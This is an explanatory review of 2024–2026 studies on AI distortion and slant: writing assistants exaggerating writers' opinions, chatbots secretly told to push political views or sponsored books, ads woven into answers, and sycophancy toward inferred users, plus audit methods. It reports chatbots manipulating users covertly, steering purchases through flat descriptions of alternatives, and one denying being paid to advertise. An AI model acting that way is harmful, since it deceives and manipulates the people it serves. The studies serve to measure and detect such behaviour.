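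AI doesn't always make opinions look stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who had a chatbot generate much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher than among people who wrote alone. This result may differ from the British study's because these writers could give the chatbot only the question, whereas the models in the British study always received some indication of the writer's view.

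The size of the distortion depended heavily on what the writer supplied. The table shows the average change in either direction across the 20 qualities readers rated from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 5.9 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.5 |

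Bullet points were hardly better than a bare number, and for extremity they were the worst input. This may be because people listing the reasons for a view tend to leave out their doubts, and a model given only the list can't put them back. The choice of model made almost no difference, as all three averaged between 8.3 and 8.4 points.

### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments tested whether the altered impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 readers played a game in which they received 20 pence for each paragraph and could send any part of it to the author. They were meant to believe that the money they sent would triple and that the author would decide how much to return. Readers trusted the AI-assisted writers substantially more. Both sets of paragraphs came from the same people, so the extra trust can't have reflected a difference in how trustworthy the authors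 were.

For the second experiment, Röttger and colleagues selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest average change in ratings and the 200 with the smallest. Then 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted writing was more persuasive when the AI had distorted more.

That selection makes the result harder to interpret. Informativeness changed far more than anything else, so in many of the "high-distortion" pairs the AI had probably replaced a vague paragraph with a well-argued one. Better arguments could persuade readers without misrepresenting anyone. The experiment shows that heavily altered text can have more influence, but not that exaggerated confidence or extremity is the cause.

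### Objections and disclaimers

The writers in the main study also rated, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find various effects of AI. They welcomed help with the quality of their writing but generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent opinions, emotions or background.

| Effect of AI | Approximate size, in points | Writers' average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seems clearer | 9 | 81 |
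| Writing seems more informative | 23 | 73 |
| Writing seems more relevant | 8 | 72 |
| Political opinion seems more extreme | 4 | 35 |

Most writers objected to appearing more extreme, but they had approved paragraphs that made them appear so. To find out whether they had been unaware of the effect, the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. One notice said that AI tends to make a writer's political opinion seem more extreme and the writer seem less open to changing it. Another mentioned only the welcome effects on clarity and relevance, and a third listed all four effects.

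None of the notices significantly changed how often people edited the paragraphs or which version they preferred. Without a notice, people edited 23 per cent of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version 58 per cent of the time. Earlier warnings about opinionated suggestions were similarly ineffective.

However, each group had only about 150 to 190 people. Even if each writer's three choices were independent, preference would have had to fall by about 9 percentage points, or edits rise by about 8 points, for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. It would probably have missed the effect of a notice that led one writer in twenty to keep their own paragraph.

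### Changing the model instead

The researchers next tried to reduce the distortion before the text reached the writer. With 769 new writers, they gave the models only bullet points, the input that had produced the most exaggerated opinions. For some paragraphs, they added 113 words to the prompt, telling the model that AI makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. The added text did not significantly reduce the distortion (p = 0.08), though a small benefit remains possible.

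Other models also have trouble preserving writers' opinions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine models to improve or draft social media posts while preserving the voice and meaning of the original, but all nine shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts on feminism more favourable to it, whichever side the author had taken. This differs from making everyone sound more extreme, because it softens the posts of feminism's critics.

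A more elaborate method, called reranking, worked better. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and a program chose among them using two reward models. Here these networks predicted how readers would place a text on the scale from 0 (against) to 100 (for), not how much anyone would like it. One predicted the stance readers would see in a candidate. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The program then calculated:

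δ = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |own paragraph's predicted stance − 50|

A positive δ means that the candidate seems more extreme than the writer's own text, and a negative δ means that it seems more moderate. The program multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if it was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, and chose the candidate with the lowest result. The weights are in proportion to the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of error. Suppose that the prediction for the writer's own paragraph is 70:

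| Candidate's predicted stance | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 14 | 9.6 |
| 76 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 63 | −7 | 3.1 |

The program would choose the paragraph at 63, although the one at 76 is slightly closer to the writer's own. The formula uses only the distance from the middle, so a paragraph at 30, on the opposite side, would get a perfect score. In practice the bullet points make such a paragraph unlikely.

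Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. Writers preferred the reranked paragraphs to their own 49 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for ordinary AI paragraphs. Reranking also reduced AI's boost to apparent confidence and clarity by about 27 per cent each, and its boost to apparent knowledge by 17 per cent.

Röttger and colleagues think the wanted and unwanted effects are hard to separate because readers' impressions of a writer are correlated. Writers who seemed more confident also tended to seem more extreme (a correlation of 0.60), and reranking most weakened the qualities most closely tied to extremity. This is plausible, but the way the candidates were produced may also have contributed. The model wrote them in batches of five, and no group of writers received a randomly chosen candidate from a batch, so it is unclear how much of the lost appeal came from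 the selection itself. Either way, a company that adopted this version of reranking could expect its users to like the product less.

### Not noticing, or accepting a trade

Writers may approve text with effects they object to because they do not notice the distortion, or because they notice it and accept it for the sake of a clearer, more impressive paragraph. Because the disclaimers changed so little, Röttger and colleagues consider it unlikely that writers are merely unaware that AI can distort how they come across.

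But a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate opinions without seeing that it has exaggerated theirs. Someone who has just acknowledged the notice might reread the paragraph, find nothing they disagree with, and reasonably conclude that it is fine. Because they know what they meant, they may have trouble imagining how it sounds to a stranger. The shift of 4 points is also an average over thousands of paragraphs, and nobody could detect a difference that small by reading one. The disclaimers would therefore have failed whether writers were knowingly accepting a trade or couldn't find the distortion in their own text.

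Writers liked the less distorted paragraphs less in the reranking result, which shows that they valued something that tends to come with the distortion, such as a confident tone. It doesn't show that they noticed the distortion, so it isn't evidence that they knowingly accepted it in exchange for that quality.

Other experiments give some support to each explanation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. By a computer measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' own, yet participants rated them as just as true to their style as texts they had written unaided. They may have missed the remaining traces of AI, or not minded them. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users of the chatbot said their essay was less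 creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written alone. They seem to have noticed these drawbacks and accepted them. Writers can probably tell that a text doesn't sound like them more easily than they can judge how extreme it makes them look.

A better test would show writers where readers placed each paragraph, for instance 62 for their own and 74 for the AI's, and then let them choose. Those who still chose the AI's version would be accepting the distortion knowingly. The reward models could supply such figures immediately, but their predictions were off by an average of about 6 points for a finished paragraph and 9 for one predicted from bullet points, so they could reliably flag only large distortions.

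Some evidence suggests that people accept fewer flawed edits when they attend to the specific text. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students AI suggestions for revising a research proposal, half of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41 per cent, and they accepted no fewer of the good ones. However, the flaws were errors that students could check, such as invented references, whereas an overstated opinion may contain no factual error.

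Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tested an interface that shows people, as they write, how closely their text matches the AI's. It seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed, but only four people tried it. A text can also closely resemble the AI's and still state the writer's view accurately.

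## Whether people notice slant in a chatbot's answers and advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar law or for help choosing a book has much less to check the answer against than a writer who asks it to rewrite their own opinion. In experiments on political advice and on shopping, slanted chatbots changed people's choices, and many users said afterwards that they had seen no bias. The number who really failed to notice is less certain, because the studies count noticing in different ways and some of the counts are misleading.

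### Political advice from a slanted chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans in the United States and gave each a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to answer as a radical Democrat (for 95 people), a radical Republican (93) or a neutral citizen (111), without using words that would reveal its politics. They did not tell participants about the slant until the end.

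In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure subjects and gave their opinions before and after. One was a subject conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide spare money among four services, and they could revise the split after getting the chatbot's advice. They had to send at least three messages and sent five on average.

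The table shows how the budgets changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the user's.

| Users and chatbot | Schools | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's slant. Four differed significantly from the changes among users of the neutral chatbot: schools for both parties, veterans for Democrats and public safety for Republicans.

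The chatbots also changed people's opinions. The conservative chatbot lowered support for the liberal subjects among both Democrats and Republicans, and the liberal chatbot lowered support for the conservative ones. The neutral chatbot raised support for the liberal subjects in both parties, and the liberal chatbot raised it no further. A plain description of a law against wildlife trafficking may be enough to make most people favour it. If so, even a neutral answer can change opinions, and a change of opinion doesn't by itself show that the answer was slanted.

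Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations to find out how the chatbots influenced people. The three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, and the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.07). Their framing differed clearly (p < 0.001). The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and what the city owed its veterans, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. The labels are fairly rough, since the researchers checked only 5 per cent of them and didn't look for techniques that GPT-4 had missed. Still, a user watching for pushy tactics would apparently have found about as many in the neutral chatbot as in the other two.

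Slant can look mild, as it did in one conversation between a Republican and the conservative chatbot. The user asked about zoning for blocks of flats and decided to support it because it would help people who couldn't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed that the zoning could help renters, then brought up crowding, traffic and falling property values, attributing these objections to unnamed opponents. The user thanked it for "great points" and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing with it.

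### Hits, false alarms and d'

After both tasks, participants said whether the chatbots had seemed "biased in any way". In the two slanted groups, 54 per cent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Fisher and colleagues treat this as the share who correctly identified the bias and find it alarmingly low. But some people would call any chatbot biased, so the figure means little without the same share among users of the neutral chatbot.

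Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two figures. A hit is a "yes" from someone who used a slanted chatbot, and a false alarm is a "yes" from someone who used the neutral one. The measure of detection, called d' (d-prime), is:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If the two rates are equal, d' is 0 and people can't tell the chatbots apart, however many people say yes.

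Suppose 40 per cent of the neutral chatbot's users had called it biased. Then d' would be 0.10 − (−0.25) = 0.35. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a person who tried a slanted and a neutral chatbot and said which seemed more biased would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

The real false-alarm rate was much lower, at 15 per cent. Fisher and colleagues don't state it, but it can be calculated from the tables in their appendix. Of the 195 people who judged their chatbot correctly, 101 were in the slanted groups. The other 94 must have been among the 111 users of the neutral chatbot, so 17 of those users called it biased.

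| Case | Hits | False alarms | d' | Right when choosing between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 54% | 40% | 0.35 | 60% |
| Implied by the appendix | 54% | 15% | 1.1 | 78% |

With samples of this size, the true d' could be from about 0.8 to 1.5. Even at 0.8, participants would have been considerably better at telling the chatbots apart than "54 per cent" suggests. Many seem to have been reluctant to call a chatbot biased without strong evidence, which would lower both rates.

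A d' of 1.1 may still slightly overstate how well users noticed the slant. They didn't have to say which way the chatbot leaned, so someone who mistook the conservative chatbot for a liberal one would count as a hit. The instructions also called for radical views, and a milder slant would presumably be harder to notice.

### Did noticing help?

Fisher and colleagues report that people who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. They acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to find a difference, and that they could not randomly assign people to notice the bias.

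The analysis could also miss a real effect of noticing the slant. The researchers scored changes of opinion on one scale, with liberal shifts negative and conservative shifts positive, and reported a single effect of noticing across both slanted groups. Suppose each slanted chatbot moves people two points its way and noticing halves this. Users of the liberal chatbot who noticed would end up one point to the right of those who didn't, and users of the conservative chatbot who noticed would end up one point to the left. These differences would cancel out, so noticing would seem to have no effect even though it had halved the chatbots' influence. A fairer test would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each chatbot.

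The same problem affects a more hopeful result that knowing about AI gives some protection. On the conservative subjects, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted in a more liberal direction than other Democrats. But the analysis again estimates one effect for all the chatbots, and a general shift to the left would weaken the conservative chatbot's influence while adding to the liberal one's.

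### Choosing a book

Shopping gives researchers a more concrete outcome than opinions, because they can see which product a person picks. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

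About 400 people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For three other groups, it had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot was also told to be subtle.

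| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would give 20 per cent in the first column, so persuasion had a very large effect. This effect did not differ significantly between the five models. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself.

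Participants who reported bias or promotion then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, with a score of zero for everyone who reported nothing, so it reflects both whether people noticed bias and whether they correctly identified the sponsored books. In the persuasion group, 80 per cent of the books that people named were sponsored, but detection accuracy was only 17.9 per cent, mainly because 78 per cent of people reported nothing.

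Interpreting these figures also requires a false-alarm rate. Every chatbot in the experiment promoted books in some way, but the one that only listed sponsored books first is a rough substitute for a chatbot with no promotion. About 38 per cent of the books its users named were sponsored, which is not far above chance, so most of their reports were probably false alarms. Using its 10.7 per cent reporting rate as the false-alarm rate gives a d' of about 0.5 for persuasion, 0.2 for subtle persuasion and 1.0 for persuasion with labels. The true values are a little higher if some of those users correctly noticed the order of the books. Without labels, people were apparently worse at detecting these chatbots than Fisher and colleagues' participants were at detecting political ones.

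At least some people were influenced without reporting any bias. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 points over the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, but only 22 per cent of people reported bias. Even if all of them had changed their choice because of the chatbot, another 12 in every 100 people must have done so without reporting bias. The subtle chatbot raised the share by 14 points and 15 per cent reported bias, so everyone it influenced could have reported it.

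The promotion was hard to see partly because much of it was in the descriptions of other books. The chatbots added caveats to the books that weren't sponsored or described them flatly, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. A reader who has never heard of a novel can't easily tell that its description is duller than it should be. Caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives were the two techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the techniques at random, so they can't be sure that these caused the choices.

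### Labels and second thoughts

The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. A 15-point reduction would cancel more than two-fifths of the chatbot's effect, so labels may be more useful than the headline result suggests. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others, because the researchers tested the labelled chatbot in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January, with different participants.

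Oddly, 60 per cent of people in the labelled group reported no bias or promotion, even though they had been shown a warning about it and the labels. Some may have ignored both. Salvi and colleagues suggest that others noticed that a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to the way the chatbot talked about it. Others may have seen the promotion but answered "no" because it was openly disclosed and they felt it had not steered them.

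The experiment also tested whether learning about the sponsorship changed people's choices. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 per cent in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. In the main persuasion group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while 5 who had taken the dollar now kept the book.

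Most people therefore stood by a choice they now knew the chatbot had promoted. They may have liked the book even though it was sponsored. The drop was as large in the labelled group as in the others, which suggests that people learned something from the explanation afterwards that they had not learned from the labels.

### What subtlety costs

In this experiment, telling the chatbot to be subtle made its promotion harder to notice but also much less effective. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points and reports of bias by 12 points, while subtle persuasion raised them by 14 and 4 points. Being subtle reduced both effects by roughly the same proportion, about 60 and 66 per cent.

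The subtle chatbot therefore seems to have used less persuasion, rather than hiding the same amount. Its conversations support this. It made about half as many extra appeals to the reader's personal tastes when describing sponsored books, and it largely stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. Such differences statistically account for over 90 per cent of the gap in sponsored choices between the two chatbots. The proportions are uncertain, however, because the 4-point rise in reports of bias could be due to chance.

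The subtle chatbot led people to choose sponsored books about 50 per cent more often than simply listing them first did, with hardly any more complaints of bias. A business that depends on repeat customers, such as a booking site, might well prefer this smaller effect to a larger one that more customers would notice.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People have less reason to expect a sales pitch when a chatbot is helping them plan meals or write a cover letter than when they are choosing a product. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, though some had earlier described advertising in chatbots as a "last resort".

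Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked brand names into its answers. They told 179 people that the study was assessing the chatbot's personality. Each person used a version with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement. The chatbot ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and advertised about eight times per conversation on average.

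Depending on the group, 67 to 88 per cent of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned the training sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others took the advertisers' links for references. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than did people who used it without advertisements. Each group had only about 30 people, and Holtz warns that some comparisons may have found no difference because they lacked statistical power.

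Noticing a brand in a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that a reader detected an advertisement, because chatbots without sponsors also mention brands. Software faces a similar difficulty. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) reports that classifiers reliably found advertisements that GPT-4 had inserted into answers from two AI search services. But some of the original answers already contained language that resembled advertising, especially where they reused text from a brand's website.

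Tang and colleagues also report that 49.15 per cent of participants did not notice any advertisements even with a disclosure. This figure appears to come from the 29 of 59 participants who said they hadn't noticed the "Sponsored" link. Someone could miss a small link in the corner and still realise that the chatbot was promoting running shoes, so the figure measures how visible the label was.

Only four people clicked the link, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. In another case, the chatbot added a plug for the design service Canva to a teacher's cover letter, as though the teacher were recommending it. The teacher noticed and objected. If the letter had been sent with the plug in it, an employer would have had no way of knowing it was an advertisement.

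### When the slant opposes the user

People may notice slant more readily when it goes against their own views. Users of writing assistants were three times as likely to call the suggestions unbalanced when they disagreed with them. Fisher and colleagues don't show whether this is also true of chatbots, because they report the share of people in each party who noticed slant (54 per cent for both), not whether people noticed it more when the chatbot opposed them. In their sample conversations, some people grew frustrated with an opposing chatbot and argued with it, while others objected and then accepted its advice.

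*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, cites evidence that people are more open to opposing views from a chatbot than from a person because they think the chatbot is less biased and less intent on persuading them. That openness could be good for debate, but it would also make a slanted chatbot more persuasive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people believe that a chatbot is against their side. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The stronger version of this message added a picture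 of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a message, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger message, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). People who read the stronger message also wrote more and argued more. Both versions of the message reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that chatbots can be biased and that companies try to correct this. This fits the evidence from political chatbots that a notice works better when it states the direction of the bias.

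But these messages didn't make anyone better at detecting slant. Every group talked to the same chatbot with the same instructions, so the messages caused the increase in people saying it was biased against their party. A warning like this makes people readier to call any chatbot biased, which raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate and can leave d' unchanged. The messages also made people learn less from the chatbot, which was meant to correct a mistake.

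Even without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They may have noticed a real lean in its answers, remembered Donald Trump and others calling AI "woke", or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots that checked news headlines and found that political differences between user and chatbot protected people only slightly from its influence. The chatbots changed people's trust in true and false headlines whether or not they shared the user's politics, even when their answers were wrong or inconclusive. A chatbot's politics mattered only for headlines far from the user's own views, where trust rose less if the chatbot was also ideologically distant.

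### What each study counted as noticing

The results range from under 20 to nearly 90 per cent largely because the studies measured different things.

| Study | What counted as noticing | Result | What the measure can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Calling the chatbots biased "in any way" | 54%, against 15% for a neutral chatbot | Counts people who mistook the direction |
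| Salvi and colleagues | Reporting any bias or promotion | 22% under persuasion, against 11% when sponsored books only came first | May miss people who saw the promotion but didn't feel steered |
| Salvi and colleagues | Naming the sponsored books | 18% under persuasion, against 4% | Scores everyone who reported nothing as zero |
| Tang and colleagues | Noticing products or brands | 67–88% | Counts brands that any chatbot might mention |
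| Tang and colleagues | Noticing the "Sponsored" link | About half | Measures the label, not the advertisement |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Saying that ChatGPT leans against one's own party | Higher after a warning | Rises without any change in the text |

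## Audits of slant across many outputs, and the law

Most of the chatbots in those experiments pushed hard for one side, and many users still reported no bias. A milder slant is harder for one person to notice, because a fair model's outputs also split unevenly by chance. Suppose that each suggestion from a writing assistant favours one of two sides, and that a slanted assistant favours the first side 60 per cent of the time. The chance that six or more of ten suggestions favour that side is:

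P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k from 6 to 10

Here p is the chance that a single suggestion favours the first side, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k suggestions out of ten. With p at 0.6, the chance that six or more of the ten suggestions favour the first side is 63 per cent. A fair assistant, with p at 0.5, produces such a split 38 per cent of the time, so a user who sees one learns very little about whether the assistant is slanted. Waiting for a more lopsided result doesn't help much either, because only about 5 per cent of sessions with the slanted assistant have nine or ten suggestions favouring its side.

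### How many outputs an auditor needs

An auditor can collect far more outputs than a user sees. To tell a 60 per cent lean from an even split, the number needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the slant. The two terms in the inner brackets come to 0.98 and 0.41. Dividing their sum by 0.1 and squaring gives 194. The number rises steeply as the slant gets milder:

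| Share of outputs favouring one side | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Real audits need more outputs than the formula gives. It assumes that a fair model would split evenly, but nobody knows what share of fair hotel summaries would be favourable. If the auditor has to estimate that share from a second, trusted model, detecting a model that is favourable 60 per cent of the time takes about 388 outputs from each. Labelling errors also raise the number. If a classifier mislabels one output in ten at random, a true 60 per cent looks like 58, and the auditor needs about 305 outputs even when the fair share is known to be 50 per cent.

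The formula also assumes independent outputs. If an auditor asks 20 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Asking more questions is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones.

### Classifying the stance of each text

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) audited ten models using prompts based on people's real writing requests to chatbots. They turned these requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. This produced about 2.49 million prompts, of which they used 636,000. A Llama model then sorted the responses into five classes from "only pro" to "only con", with a sixth for refusals.

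When the wording was neutral, each model gave the same class of response at least half the time on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and took a side on 111 of those. Few people would object to some of these default slants, such as writing negatively about domestic violence. Others are contested in the United States, including GPT-4o-mini's consistent support for gender-inclusive language.

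The half-the-time rule can miss a mild slant. If 30 per cent of responses were "only pro", 30 per cent "mostly pro" and the rest neutral, no class would reach half, even though 60 per cent favoured the same side. The classifier almost never confused support with opposition but often confused "only" with "mostly", so it measures how one-sided a response is less reliably than which side it favours.

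Another weakness of sentiment classifiers is that a text's tone can differ from its stance. Neither kind of classifier detects a missing fact, such as the noise complaints that a hotel summary leaves out. An auditor can find that omission only by comparing the summary with the reviews. A chatbot's answer about immigration has no such source, so the auditor must first decide which facts a fair answer would include, and people with different politics will choose different facts.

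### Swapping the party or the product

An auditor who uses matched prompts doesn't need an outside baseline. They send the same request twice, changing only the party or product it names, and compare the answers. For a booking site, they could submit identical reviews for a hotel that pays commission and one that doesn't.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A pair might ask for one essay defending Democratic health policy and another defending Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

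| Model | Even-handed | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can change these scores appreciably. GPT-5 might have scored differently with ChatGPT's system prompt.

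A model can score high and still have a strong default slant, because arguing well for either side on request is a different skill from staying neutral when nobody has asked for a side. In the *IssueBench* results, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour of 167 issues when the prompt called them good and against 197 when it called them bad, but it also took a side on 111 when the prompt called them neither. Paired responses can also match in quality while both omit the same inconvenient fact.

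OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies the slant of the question. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers on whether they dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side or refused without good reason. On a scale from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Angry liberal prompts led to the most biased answers.

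This scale doesn't record the direction of slant, so it is poorly suited to measuring mild slant. A hundred answers could each get a low score while all leaning slightly the same way. To detect this, an auditor would need to record which side each answer favoured and average the results.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share depends heavily on how often people ask about politics. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, up to a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The evaluation also left out answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce slant.

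Both companies could test only the topics they thought of. If training had tied a slant to a single name, prompts that didn't include that name would not reveal it.

### Asking people who don't know which model they are reading

In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of paired answers to political questions, without naming the models. They collected 180,126 assessments covering 24 models and 30 topics. Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

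Hiding the models' names matters because someone who dislikes Elon Musk might mark down anything from Grok. But it doesn't help readers find omissions. Readers comparing two answers may notice a point that only one of them makes, but not a point missing from both. This is a real risk because the models in *IssueBench* took nearly identical stances on most issues.

When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, readers rated them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore end up with vaguer answers, even on questions where the evidence is clear. The researchers chose topics that depend mainly on values, and they caution against relying on perceived slant alone.

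### Answers that depend on who is asking

These audits treat slant as a property of the model, but several others from 2026 suggest that it also depends on the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and sometimes added one sentence about the person asking. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the range fell to 14 to 43 per cent. It rose only to 85 to 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, partly because it had less room to rise.

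The models seem to have treated an anonymous questionnaire as coming from a liberal academic. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Ordinary audits find a real lean in the answers to anonymous questionnaires, but a conservative user who has mentioned their politics may get quite different answers.

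Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this in 7,500 longer conversations, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on both sides, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users, but did not accommodate them, and it almost never took a position with other users.

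An average hides all of this, because a chatbot that flatters both sides equally scores as perfectly balanced even though every user receives slanted answers. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion and Grok 4.3 did not, although the average position hardly changed between them. Much of the variation in Claude's and Gemma's responses is in whether they answer at all, so an audit that discards refusals would miss it.

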